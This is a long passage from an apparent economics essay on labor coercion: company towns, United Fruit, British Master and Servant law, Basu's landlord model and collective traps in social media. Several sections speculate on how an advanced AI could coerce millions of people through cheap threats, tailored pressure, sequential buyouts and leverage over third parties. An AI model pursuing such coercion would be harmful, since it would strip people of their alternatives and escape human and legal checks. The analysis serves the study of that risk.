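If she kept leaving until she was free, she would meet an average of r/(1 − r) further coercive employers, which is 1 when r = 0.5 and 9 when r = 0.9. Suppose free work is worth 1 to her and average coercion is 0.1. Coercion by these other employers then reduces her outside option to 0.9 when r = 0.5 and to 0.1 when r = 0.9. She would lose another 0.1 by refusing her present employer, but his coercion does not affect her outside option.

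In the worked example, coercion adjusts too. Suppose η = 1, the value of free work stays at 0.2, and the product's price does not change.

| Chance of meeting another coercive employer | Each employer's coercion | Worker's outside option | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.55 | −1.29 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.26 | −2.17 | −2.43 |

In the last row, each employer coerces much less than before, but the worker is far worse off. Her outside option is so bad that she would work without pay even for an employer who made no threats, so each employer needs few threats of his own. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's general result, average coercion rises with r, but here that stops being true once the wage reaches zero. Someone who inspected a single employer would find him fairly mild, and would have to look at the whole market to see why his workers accept these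 terms.

The same equation helps explain why a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. A shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable and encourages coercion. But it also raises the value of free work, which discourages coercion. Historians have used each effect to explain what happened to serfs in Europe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coercion increases if the shortage directly raises the price by more than it improves workers' outside options.

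### What this suggests about an advanced AI

Acemoglu and Wolitzky had slavery, serfdom and modern forced labor in mind and did not discuss AI. Treating an AI as the employer in their model is an inference, and it holds only to the extent that the two situations are alike. But if an AI did become the stronger party, several of the model's quantities would probably change in ways that increase coercion.

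The most obvious parameter that AI could change is η, the cost of coercion. Threatening a worker used to require guards, and a guard can watch only so many people. Software can do some of the same work for almost nothing per person. *Beneficent Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on the moral failures that can occur through AI systems, gives the example of ransomware, which locks people out of their own data until they pay. A capable AI could presumably find many other ways to make refusal worse.

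Scale could reduce the cost of coercion further. In one version of the model, employers have to invest in coercion before they know whether they will meet a worker. They invest more when workers are plentiful, because the investment is less likely to be wasted. Each employer still deals with at most one worker, but an AI could use the same tool on millions of people, so the advantage of scale might be much larger.

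However, η also depends on what the law and other institutions allow, and on how much authority people give the AI. An AI that could not fire people, freeze their accounts or damage their reputations would find it hard to coerce them, no matter how clever it was. *Inter-Agent Influence*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments in which one AI agent could file binding records against another, and calls that much authority unrealistic.

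AI might also make human work more valuable, for example by taking over the tasks that slow people down. In the model, this gives the stronger party a reason to demand more effort and coerce workers more, though the workers' pay might rise at the same time. In an ordinary labor market, the same change would usually benefit workers.

The chance that someone who leaves will be coerced again is r. Someone who gives up one AI service may find that its competitors run on copies of the same system, and if those copies coerce people, r is high. The problem could be worse than in the model if the copies had a common owner. One extra unit of coercion by every copy would lower the payoff from refusing by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 units when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 0.9. A single owner would take that whole effect into account, while each employer in the model ignores how his threats affect other employers'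 workers. If the original system doesn't coerce people, its copies don't either, so moving from one to another is harmless.

An AI could also know more about the weaker party than an employer usually would. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer knows exactly what the worker's alternatives are worth, which is a strong assumption about a plantation owner. *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024) drops a similar assumption. In its model, an intermediary offers a client a menu of deals and also decides what the client gets by refusing all of them. The intermediary would choose an extreme outside option if it could observe what kind of client it was dealing with, but because it can't, its best choice is less extreme. If something similar holds for other relationships, an AI that knows people well could tailor its threats to them, and they would lose some of the protection that privacy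 now gives them.

### Assumptions that may fail

The model begins after the employer and the worker have met, and employers do not compete to attract workers. An employer offers a worker something only to stop her from running away. These assumptions fit serfs, who were tied to the land, but most people today can choose whether to use an AI service and which one. Someone who expected a payoff of −0.50 would stay away if staying away still left her with 0.20.

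But competition protects a worker from coercion only if she sees it coming. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite evidence that many forced laborers today took their jobs because they were promised good conditions, and learned the truth at a plantation or mine they were not allowed to leave. Competition could likewise fail to protect the users of an AI service if they chose it for its attractive terms before it had any power over them.

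The example also assumes that the worker has no money. Many people who deal with an advanced AI will have savings or property, which gives an employer more to take if he can reach it. Suppose the worker can pay any fine that the employer demands. He can then charge her for failure, and coercion lets him take money from her whether the project succeeds or fails. An extra unit of coercion brings him a full unit instead of a, so with η = 1 he raises g from 0.70 to 1, and her payoff falls from −0.50 to −0.80. Her outside option no longer affects how much he coerces her, so improving it by 0.30 helps her by exactly 0.30. Wealth would help her if it also improved her outside option.

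The employer must also be able to punish failure. If the worst he can do to a worker who fails is pay her nothing, then in the example he offers a wage of 1, she chooses an effort of 0.5, and her payoff is 0.31. This is more than her outside option of 0.20, because he has to pay her well to make her try. The participation constraint no longer binds, so he would gain nothing by making refusal worse. Xu Lee (2019), in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, points out that punishment is often costly for the punisher. If it cost this employer enough, he would not punish, and the worker would again get 0.31. An AI that could not punish people for poor work might likewise have less reason to threaten those who refuse to work for it.

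Finally, the employer in the model needs the worker's effort. He gains from coercion because it lowers the wage he must pay for that effort, and if a were zero he would have no wage to cut. An AI that needed no human effort would not have this reason to coerce people, although they might still lose out in other ways. It could also want something else from them, such as their money, data or permission. These are more like the fines in the example, since people can hand them over without further effort, and each unit of coercion could then get the AI a full unit of whatever it wanted.

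## How employers restricted workers' alternatives

An employer can make refusal worse for a worker only by controlling something she would need after saying no, such as a house, a plot of land or the legal right to take another job. American coal companies in the early 1900s seem to have controlled many of these things. Singh (2023) describes how U.S. Steel owned the houses and schools in Gary, West Virginia, and ran the government. The reputation of such towns for leaving miners no way out seems exaggerated in many cases, judging by the prices, wages and records of who left that economic historians have since examined.

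### Coal miners and the company store

In the early 1920s, 65 to 80 percent of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 percent in most of the Midwest, according to US Coal Commission figures cited in Boyd's *The Company Town*. Under the leases Boyd describes, a miner could generally rent a house only while he worked for the company, which could usually end the lease with five days' notice. Companies evicted strikers this way. Some also kept peddlers and deliveries from independent stores out of town, and some, mostly in the early years, made miners buy from the company store.

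A miner in a company town who lost his job also lost his home. This is an exit cost, because it hurt only miners who had already moved to the town, not men who turned down the job before moving.

Although high prices at the company store would have worsened the job rather than the alternatives to it, they are a useful test of whether miners could leave, because a company could have charged trapped miners almost anything. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, found that company stores generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby. In the Coal Commission's 1922 survey, they charged 4.2 percent more in southern West Virginia and 7 percent more in Alabama. Prices in the New River district were about 9 percent higher than in nearby Charleston, but freight accounted for about half of the difference for flour and 22 percent for oats.

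Fishback argues that mines competed for workers, and that miners compared whole packages of wages, rent and prices. If shopping at a mine's store cost a miner $2 more a month, the mine had to make up the difference somehow or he would go elsewhere. One nonunion operator cut his store prices "to the bone" to attract workers when business picked up. Companies with exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 percent less, which suggests that wages adjusted to living conditions. Fishback adds that companies' treatment of miners varied with how badly they needed workers.

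Companies seldom carried a miner's debt for longer than two weeks, contrary to the popular memory of miners who owed too much ever to leave. Longer debts could have tied miners to a company more firmly than housing did. Companies issued scrip, a private currency for use at their stores. Fishback found that scrip was an advance on wages and that miners got the rest of their pay in cash on payday. Miners who needed cash early lost money by selling scrip, because outside buyers in West Virginia in 1908 paid only 65 to 85 percent of its face value.

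Many men did leave. Between 1910 and 1923, from 16 to 37 percent of the men who came to the Stonega company's mines on transportation, as recruits did, left without working there, often for other mines. In a later survey of American labor markets around 1900, Fishback (1998) concluded that these markets worked better than reformers of the time had claimed, though far from perfectly. According to the survey's figures for 1921, which the blog post *Unfettered* reproduces, the number of coal workers who left a mine's payroll for more than a month was about 115 percent of the average number employed. This was almost identical to the rate at manufacturing firms with fewer than 1,000 workers a few years earlier, although many mines were far more isolated.

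The same survey suggests that miners had their own reasons to rent, since renting left them with less to lose if they quit. A miner who bought a house next to an isolated mine would have had to sell it to leave, probably at a bad price if the mine was doing poorly. The mine's owner could then have cut his pay, knowing that he had a lot to lose by going.

### Did coal companies have power over wages?

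*Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining* (Boal, 1995) tested directly for monopsony, an employer's power to hold down wages because its workers have few other places to go. Boal used county-level data on nonunion coal mining in West Virginia from 1897 to 1932 to estimate how strongly the supply of workers responded to wages.

In the textbook version, an employer with this power pays a wage that satisfies

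(value of an extra worker's output − wage) / wage = 1/ε

where ε is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when the wage rises by 1 percent. If ε is 2, a worker adds 50 percent more than her wage, so a worker paid $2 a day brings in $3. If ε is 20, she brings in only $2.10. The employer's power therefore depends on how many workers it would lose by paying less.

Miners might take time to move, so Boal estimated both a short-run and a long-run response and calculated the gap as a weighted average of the two. The value of 1/ε was modest in the short run and very small in the long run. He concluded that coal operators had "little, if any" monopsony power.

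Boyd disagrees in part. He built an index of food prices to compare mining districts, a comparison the Coal Commission had declined to make. Food cost up to 15 percent less in districts where few miners lived in company towns. Money incomes also tended to be higher there, and after adjusting for food prices, he found that real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher. He inferred that miners could move easily within a district but not between districts.

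His index covers only food, which made up about 45 percent of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia and about 30 percent around Illinois. Unions were also strong in Illinois, which may explain some of the difference in pay. Fishback notes that many people moved in and out of coal mining, which is hard to reconcile with miners being stuck in one district. Still, a 70 percent difference is a lot to leave unexplained. If Boyd is right, a West Virginia miner could leave a bad employer, but his freedom to change mines guaranteed him only about what nearby mines paid, which may have been much less than miners earned in Illinois.

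Changing mines also helps only if mine owners compete for workers. When they agree on a wage, a worker can have several alternatives that are all equally bad. Cartels were legal in Belgium throughout the nineteenth century, and Delabastita and Rubens (2023) chose Belgian coal mining to study wage-fixing because employers there colluded openly.

The evidence that miners could quit also does little to show whether they could strike. Naidu and Yuchtman, in *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History*, found that when the price of a firm's product rose, its employees earned significantly more than very similar workers at other firms. In a perfectly competitive labor market, the firm would have paid the going wage and kept the extra revenue. Workers could evidently bargain for a share of it, and they went on strike to raise wages. The government often sided with employers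 by sending police or militia, and judges issued injunctions against strikes.

A miner who quits gives up his house and looks for work elsewhere, whereas a striker refuses the current terms but wants to stay. Coal companies left miners fairly free to quit, but made striking harder by evicting strikers. So Fishback's findings show that many miners could escape poor terms by moving, but not that they were free to refuse those terms together.

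### United Fruit and the coffee harvest

The United Fruit Company had an even stronger local position in Costa Rica. From 1899 to 1984, it was the only employer on a large land concession where it grew bananas, and it required its workers to live there. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) nevertheless found that the company had a lasting positive effect on local living standards.

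The company had picked its land, so the study could not simply compare plantations with the rest of the country. It compared land on either side of a stretch of the border that the government had redrawn in 1904 to settle a dispute. The new line roughly followed a river but went around existing plots, so similar land ended up on both sides. The law prevented the company from buying back the land it lost, and hardly anyone had lived there before the company came.

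*Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020), an earlier draft, compares 8,786 households within five kilometers of this border, using censuses from 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011. A household counts as poor if it lacks adequate housing, sanitation, education or means of consumption. About 48 percent of households were poor on average, but the rate was 12.4 percentage points lower on the company's side. The company left in 1984, but the gap remained in 2011, 56 percent smaller than in 1973.

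In *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) repeated the analysis along every part of the border where the land was similar on both sides, and found a difference of 10.3 percentage points among 13,850 households. The difference disappeared when they used hypothetical borders two or four kilometers to either side of the real one, which compared people who had all lived on the same side of the real border. The original difference is therefore unlikely to reflect only a gradual change in prosperity across the region.

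The company's schools and hospitals probably explain much of the difference. Between 1947 and 1963, the company spent on average 23 percent more per pupil than the government did. Its hospitals served mainly its own workers and their families, and between 1907 and 1917 they spent more than twice as much on patients on the company's payroll as on others.

Managers had a practical reason for this generosity, since workers kept leaving. Coffee growers in the highlands paid well during the harvest. In one division, a superintendent estimated that laborers stayed less than two months on average. The company's 1925 medical report recommended housing, gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, and argued that the company had to take an interest in its people "if we may hope to retain their services indefinitely".

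Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested whether workers with better alternatives got more from the company. They measured how suitable the land outside each plantation district was for growing coffee, giving more weight to nearby land. Coffee suitability is a good proxy for workers' alternatives because coffee land was associated with higher farm wages but lies at altitudes where bananas grow slowly. When this measure was one percentage point higher in 1973, households in the district were 2.8 percentage points less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011.

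They call this a "heroic calculation" and treat it as suggestive. It measures later poverty because the company's spending records are not detailed enough to compare districts. It also assumes that nearby coffee land helped these districts only by raising wages while the company was there. But coffee growers may have kept providing jobs and customers after 1984, in which case the company would deserve less of the credit.

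The draft also uses a model of the whole economy to estimate how the company would have affected Costa Rica if workers had been less mobile. In this model, the company raised welfare in the country by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. If workers had been unable to move at all, the company might not have had to pay them. These estimates depend on the model much more than the border comparison does, but they suggest that the company's effect on Costa Rica depended more on whether its workers could leave than on its good intentions.

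Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten ask why United Fruit didn't attack its workers' alternatives, as the employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would. One plausible reason is that other people owned the highland coffee farms and needed workers for the harvest, so the company had no practical way to make work there less attractive. It could still make its own land more attractive.

A family that left the plantation lost its free house, school and doctor, so the amenities that improved the job also made it harder to leave. In the model, the company pays workers mostly in amenities and keeps wages low, whereas under competition it would pay them mostly in wages. Company officials wrote in their 1922 report that people in stable communities "can be kept under more strict control".

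### Prosecuting workers who quit

British employers had a more direct way to stop workers from leaving, because under Master and Servant law it was a crime until 1875 for a worker to break an employment contract. The earliest English labor laws applied most clearly to farm workers. As industry grew, Parliament passed acts that extended criminal penalties to new trades. Naidu and Yuchtman trace these acts in *Web Appendix to “Coercive Contract Enforcement”*.

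In *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) compared how often employers prosecuted workers under these laws across districts of England and Wales as the prices of the main industrial products rose and fell. When demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, so did prosecutions in the districts that produced them.

Suppose a miner has agreed to work for a year at 20 shillings a week, and a coal boom raises the going wage to 25. The miner now has more reason to break his contract, because he could earn 5 shillings more a week elsewhere, and his employer has more reason to stop him, because a replacement would cost 25 shillings a week. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an early version of this study to support their prediction that employers coerce more when labor is worth more to them.

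In Naidu and Yuchtman's model, unlike Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, the threat does not deter every worker, so some break their contracts and employers prosecute them. The court records must still miss most of the law's effect, because they exclude workers who wanted to quit but were too frightened to try.

After the law's repeal in 1875, wages rose more in counties where there had been more prosecutions. This suggests that the law had been holding wages down, although those counties may also have differed in other ways. Wages also became more sensitive to changes in labor demand.

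Workers may not have gained by the full amount of the wage increase. Naidu and Yuchtman model the contracts as a way for workers and employers to share risk. Suppose the going wage is 16 shillings a week in bad years and 24 in good years, and an employer offers a steady 19. A worker with no savings might accept, even though the offer is one shilling below the average. But the employer loses 3 shillings a week in bad years, so he will make the offer only if the worker stays in good years, when the worker could earn 5 shillings more elsewhere. The threat of prosecution makes the worker stay. Without it, he would earn 20 shillings on average, but only 16 in bad years.

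A worker might therefore willingly accept a penalty for leaving. How reassuring this is depends on his alternatives before he signed. If another employer would have hired him without such a contract, he had reason to make the deal that the law enforced. But if every employer in the district insisted on one, he had to accept the threat of prosecution to get any work, and nothing ensured that he got much in return.

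### Land, taxes and plantations

Someone with enough good land can refuse every employer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to the Caribbean as a possible case of a labor shortage leading to coercion. Europeans introduced slavery on islands that had lost most of their people early in colonization. Planters who wanted cheap labor there had to keep workers from using their alternatives.

In parts of southern and eastern Africa, colonial governments instead reduced the value of workers' alternatives by taking good farmland for settlers and restricting where Africans could farm. Suppose a family's farm is worth 10 to it and a job at a mine would be worth 7, so the family turns the job down. If the government takes enough land to reduce the farm's value to 6, the family accepts the job, and the mine could cut its offer to 6. In the coercion model, g is 4, but the government pays for it, so a mine owner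 who would never have hired guards can still benefit.

Hut taxes could also make farming less attractive relative to wage work, without taking any land. A household owed a fixed sum each year for every dwelling, usually in cash. Miners' families owed the tax too, but it favored wage work when farmers had trouble selling their crops for cash. Suppose the tax is 2, and a family far from any market has to give up crops worth 5 to it to raise the money. The value of farming falls from 10 to 5, and the value of the job falls from 7 to 5, so a small tax has eliminated farming's advantage. A good local market for crops would have weakened this effect.

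These measures harmed people who had never dealt with an employer. A farming family could not opt out of a hut tax, whereas a man who distrusted coal companies could stay out of coal towns, and a British worker could turn down a yearly contract.

The long-term record of outright forced labor is mostly bad. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten contrast the case of United Fruit with studies of the *mita*, a forced-labor system that supplied mines in colonial Peru, and of forced rubber production in the Congo. They report that companies in such systems tended to provide few public goods, and that the affected areas could remain worse off long afterwards. One exception is the Dutch Cultivation System, under which villages had to grow sugar cane. Those villages are better off today, apparently because the sugar factories attracted other industry, but this doesn't show that the villagers of the time gained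 from being forced.

### Which limits would an advanced AI share?

These employers and governments all left some alternatives unrestricted, usually because those alternatives were beyond their control. None of these studies discusses AI, so the last column of the table is an inference about it.

| Case | What the stronger party controlled | What it could not easily reach | Would an advanced AI have the same limit? |
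|---|---|---|---|
| Coal towns | Housing, stores and sometimes local government | Other mines and industries, and recruits who had not arrived | Only if people can turn to services that it does not control |
| United Fruit | Jobs, housing, schools and hospitals on its land | Coffee farms in the highlands | Perhaps not, if it has power in many industries |
| British employers before 1875 | The threat of prosecution for quitting | Workers who had not signed, and Parliament's power to repeal the law | Yes if it needs courts, but less so if it can cut people off itself |
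| Colonial governments | Access to land and the need for cash | Crop markets and places beyond their rule | Yes, unless it gains similar influence over a government |

Distance mattered most in the coal towns, where a company dominated its valley because the valley was isolated. That isolation also meant the company had little hold over people anywhere else. Boyd notes that company towns declined as cars and highways spread. Better communications might not weaken an AI in this way, because it could deal with people everywhere at once without needing to isolate them first.

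United Fruit's workers could leave to work on a different crop as well as in a different place. A banana company has no particular advantage in coffee, but a general-purpose AI might be useful in both industries. A worker who left one could then find the same system deciding whether to hire her in the other. To restrict her alternatives this way, the AI would need real authority over hiring or pay. If coffee growers used it only to plan their harvests, their farms would still be a genuine alternative.

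British employers depended on magistrates to punish workers, so they lost that threat when Parliament changed the law. An AI that had to sue people would be in much the same position. An AI that managed people's accounts, payments or work tools might be able to penalize them without anyone's approval. A legislature could still forbid this, but it would need a way to detect violations.

The need to recruit also gave employers a reason to treat workers well. *Unfettered*, which views these labor markets more favorably than Fishback does, argues that a company would find few new workers if its existing ones wrote home that life there was terrible. An AI service that needed new users would have a similar reason to treat its present ones well, though this reason would weaken once almost everyone had joined.

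Of the limits on employers, an advanced AI seems least likely to share the need for workers. United Fruit's managers built schools because people kept leaving to pick coffee and the bananas still had to be harvested. If an AI could do the harvesting itself, it would lose little when people left. Good alternatives would still help people live without the AI, but would no longer give it much reason to offer them a better deal.

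## When other people's acceptance makes refusal worse

The mine owners gained from colonial land seizures and hut taxes that they had not paid for. A party that deals with many people can gain in a similar way without a government, guards or courts, because one person's answer can affect what the others get by refusing. The party may only have to choose whom it deals with and on what terms.

### A landlord, a labourer and a merchant

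Most economic models treat each relationship separately, so turning down a job has no effect on whether the local shop will serve you. Basu's *One Kind of Power* (1986) drops this assumption. In his model, a landlord hires a labourer, and both buy from the same merchant. An ordinary landlord would tell the labourer to accept his offer or get no work from him. Basu's landlord adds that he will stop buying from the merchant if the merchant serves a labourer who has refused.

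Suppose that buying from the merchant is worth 10 to the labourer, and that the job would cost him 20 in effort. If he can refuse the job and still buy from the merchant, he turns down any wage below 20. If refusing also means losing the merchant, his payoff from refusing falls from 10 to 0, and he will accept a wage as low as 10. At that wage, he is 10 worse off than if he had never met the landlord.

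The merchant goes along with this because the landlord is his bigger customer. If the landlord's business is worth 8 to him and the labourer's is worth 3, he would rather lose the labourer. Basu's model has only one labourer, but the same reasoning suggests a limit to the threat. If four such labourers refuse together, their business is worth 12, and the merchant does better to keep them and lose the landlord.

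The landlord uses only his freedom not to trade, a freedom we normally allow everyone. Basu argues that he still coerces the labourer, much as a mugger would. Before the landlord took an interest in him, the labourer could shop freely. Now he can't return to that position even by refusing. This is also coercion by Zimmerman's test, because the landlord is the one preventing his return.

### Would the landlord carry out his threat?

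After the labourer has refused, the landlord gains nothing directly by punishing anyone. If the merchant ignores him and serves the labourer, the landlord has to go without the merchant's goods or back down. A labourer who works this out might refuse, expecting the landlord not to carry out his threat.

Basu acknowledges the problem, which he takes from Amartya Sen, but does not really solve it. He uses Nash equilibrium, in which each person's plan is the best response to everyone else's plans. This allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. He defends the choice by pointing out that people make threats in real life, and suggests that a landlord could have a reputation for vindictiveness. Such a reputation would give the landlord a reason to follow through if he expects to deal with other labourers who will hear about it.

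Hatlebakk (2011) extended the model in *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* and found that the threat is easier to believe when there are several merchants, probably because the landlord can boycott one and buy from another. Hatlebakk also used household survey data from Nepal to estimate how rural wages vary with the number of landlords and the distance to merchants and outside markets. The results support the model, and the landlords' influence through merchants depends on their number. But wage data aren't direct evidence that anyone made such a threat, and having more landlords could also raise wages simply because they compete for workers.

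In another of Basu's models, a king demands a payment from everyone, and people count as disloyal if they don't pay or if they trade with someone disloyal. Suppose a person saves 5 by not paying, but loses 1 from the king's displeasure and 10 if everyone else shuns her. She pays because she expects the others to shun her if she doesn't, and they would do so for fear of being shunned themselves. The king could stop punishing people and still collect his money, because the shunning doesn't depend on him. It could even enforce a pointless ritual that everybody dislikes, with no king at all.

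Basu then imagines two provinces that never trade with each other. Everyone in one province could pay while nobody in the other does, even if the people who pay care less about the king's favour. So an outsider could easily mistake their fear of losing their trading partners for loyalty. Those who pay would all be better off if they refused together, but whoever proposes this may count as disloyal too, and each person doubts that enough others would join.

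### Paying to keep something from a rival

A seller can also make refusal worse by supplying the item to someone the refuser fears. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but worried about who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Russia is also thought to have cancelled around $900 million of Ukraine's debt.

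Their model has one seller, one object and several possible buyers, each of whom loses something if another buyer gets the object. When everyone knows these losses, the seller does best with the following procedure:

1. The seller announces who will get the object and what each buyer must pay, depending on who takes part.
2. Each buyer decides whether to take part. The seller can't charge a buyer who stays out, or force the object on her.
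3. If everyone takes part, the seller carries out the plan. If one buyer stays out, the object goes to whichever rival she fears most.

For example, suppose three countries would suffer these losses:

| Who gets the weapon | A loses | B loses | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | – | 7 |
| C | 3 | 2 | – |

Suppose also that the weapon is worth only 4 to any country that owns it. If A stays out, B gets the weapon and A loses 6, so A will pay up to 6 to take part. By the same reasoning, B will pay up to 8 and C up to 7. The seller collects 21 and keeps the weapon. Selling it would bring in less, because each country pays to avoid the outcome it fears most, and the seller would have to charge the other two countries less if their rival got the weapon.

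If the weapon were worth 10 to C, the seller would sell it to C for 17. A would still pay 3 and B would still pay 6, because neither of them fears C most, so the seller would get 26 in total. Each country, including the one that bought the weapon, would end up as badly off as if it had refused to take part.

The usual participation constraint holds here, since no buyer pays more than taking part is worth to her. But all the buyers would have been better off if the seller had never existed. Jehiel and colleagues write that buyers cannot "escape to the moon", meaning that they can't avoid the harm by ignoring the sale.

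They could all agree to stay out, so that nobody would pay and the seller would keep the weapon. But any country that broke the agreement could then buy the weapon for slightly less than it is worth to that country. Jehiel and colleagues find that such boycotts fail unless buyers can pay each other to stay in them. With side payments, the buyers can usually find an agreement that beats any given selling procedure. But a seller who knows the agreement can design another procedure that gives some of them a reason to break it.

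The seller also has to be able to commit to its threat. This is a strong assumption for nuclear weapons, because a government might not want to arm the state that everyone else fears most. It is more plausible for a patent, which Jehiel and colleagues also discuss, because if one company rejects the patent holder's offer, the holder would normally be happy to license the invention to that company's main competitor.

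### Buying people out one at a time

The stronger party may not need to threaten anyone if each person's alternatives depend on what the others choose. When most of a town's customers leave an independent shop, it closes, and the rest have to go elsewhere too. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies a party that offers contracts to several people, each of whom does better without a contract when more of the others also go without one.

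Suppose three farmers run a market together, and a trading company wants to sign them all up. Staying independent is worth 9 to each farmer if all three do it, 6 if only two do, and 2 if only one does. If each farmer considers only how many are independent when her offer arrives, the company can offer 9 to the first, 6 to the second and 2 to the third. It signs all three for a total of 17, although staying independent together was worth 27 to them.

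Farmers who think ahead may accept even less. Suppose that each gets a single offer, a refusal is final, and a signed farmer is worth 7 to the company. After the first farmer has signed, the second knows that if she refuses, the company will still pay the third farmer 6, for a profit of 1. The second would then be alone with 2, so she accepts an offer of just over 2. The third farmer is now the only one left and also accepts just over 2.

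The first farmer does better. If she refused, the company would have to pay the second farmer 9 and the third 6, or 15 for two farmers worth only 14 to it, so it would sign neither. She therefore holds out for 9, and the company pays about 13 in total. But if each signed farmer were worth 10 to the company, it would sign the other two even if the first refused. That would leave her the only one unsigned, so she too would accept just over 2, and the company would sign all three for about 6.

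Genicot and Ray found the same general pattern. The stronger party makes good offers to some people first, then much lower offers to the rest, close to the worst outside option anyone could have. If it can approach the same people repeatedly, they can sometimes hold out for a while but eventually give in. Even if they are extremely patient, they end up with clearly less than they had when everyone was free.

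Another problem arises if all three farmers get their offers at the same time. Each will hold out for 9 if she expects the other two to refuse. But if each expects the others to accept, she expects to be left alone with 2 if she refuses, so offers just above 2 can win everyone. Genicot and Ray deliberately rule out this sort of coordination failure, so their result doesn't depend on it.

The company can win even when its winning destroys value. If each farmer is worth 7 to the company, together they are worth 21, which is 6 less than their independence was worth to them. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) gives a related general result. If people avoid coordination failures, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome when their outside options don't depend on what others do, but it may not when those options do.

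A binding agreement would protect the farmers. Suppose they agree, before the company arrives, that nobody may sign unless all three do. A farmer who refuses then keeps all three independent, so she compares her offer with 9. The company has to pay 27 in total and gives up if signing them all is worth only 21 to it.

They could instead agree that anyone who signs must compensate those who are still independent. The first farmer to sign makes the other two worse off by 3 each, so she owes 6 and needs an offer of 15. The second makes the third worse off by 4 and needs an offer of 10, while the third needs only 2. These offers also add up to 27. The agreement has to be enforceable, though, because a farmer who had merely promised to stay independent could gain by taking an offer of 10.

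### What students would pay to leave social media together

Social media may work similarly, since people who stay off a platform can miss more as their friends join it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure this among US college students. In 2023 they asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users what it would take for them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

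Each student considered three situations. In the first, she would deactivate while everyone else carried on as usual. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participating students at her university to deactivate in return for money, and she decided only about her own account. In the third, she said how much she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students, including her, deactivate.

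The students had a reason to answer honestly. For the first question, a computer would draw an amount of money, and a student chosen for the study would be paid that amount for deactivating only if she had said she would accept it. Asking for more than she would really accept could not raise her payment, but it could make her miss a deal she wanted. The campus-wide versions would go ahead only if the researchers recruited over two-thirds of the students at a university.

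| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves alone | needs to be paid $55 | needs to be paid $47 |
| The others have been asked to leave | needs to be paid $39 | needs to be paid $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The top row shows that the average user is $55 better off every four weeks with TikTok than if she alone left it, which doesn't mean that TikTok makes her better off overall. Compared with her no-interaction baseline, a campus without TikTok, she is $24 worse off. Adding the two suggests that being the only one without TikTok leaves her $79 below that baseline.

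Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist. When non-users are included, the average student would pay $43 to remove TikTok and $9 to remove Instagram, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same economists. When the economists asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

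People may not leave by themselves once others start to go. In the middle row of the table, most users still wanted money to give up their own accounts after the others had been asked to leave. So the students probably need something like the farmers' binding agreement, because each would be tempted to stay while the rest left.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, and the students valued those highly even when the question was about everyone losing them. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from a dislike of technology companies or from questions that pushed the students towards negative answers.

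The exact amounts are less certain. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to join the study, and those who declined probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of the willing said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of the unwilling. The study also covered only students, during their summer break. But participants saw only about a 45 percent chance that the campus-wide Instagram deactivation would happen, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The figures might therefore have been more negative if everyone had expected the deactivation to happen.

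Most of this loss comes from non-users' friends deciding to join, but a company can add to it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts, and X blocks them from seeing full threads. Features like these can attract users by making it worse to stay away, without improving the product. Some of the economists have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together. They say it is an open question whether many people will want this.

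### An AI that deals with millions of people

None of these studies discusses an advanced AI, but several of the conditions they describe would be easier for an AI to meet. A trading company has to send someone to each farmer, while an AI could talk to millions of people separately, work out whose departure would hurt the others most, and approach those people first with good offers. It could then lower its offers as other people's alternatives got worse, which a company that posts one price for everyone can't do.

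An AI could also make its offers before people could agree on a response. The farmers' agreement works because they make it before the offers arrive. If an AI made everyone an offer on the same afternoon, with a deadline that evening, people would have to guess what the others were doing, and they might well guess that most would accept.

Threats through third parties might also become more credible. Basu's merchant obeys because the landlord is a bigger customer than the labourer. If shops, banks and employers all relied on the same AI, it would matter far more to each of them than any one person who had refused its terms. The AI would also have more reason than a landlord to protect a reputation for following through, since millions of later decisions could depend on that reputation. It would still need the authority to withdraw its services from those businesses, and its owners or the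 law could deny it that authority.

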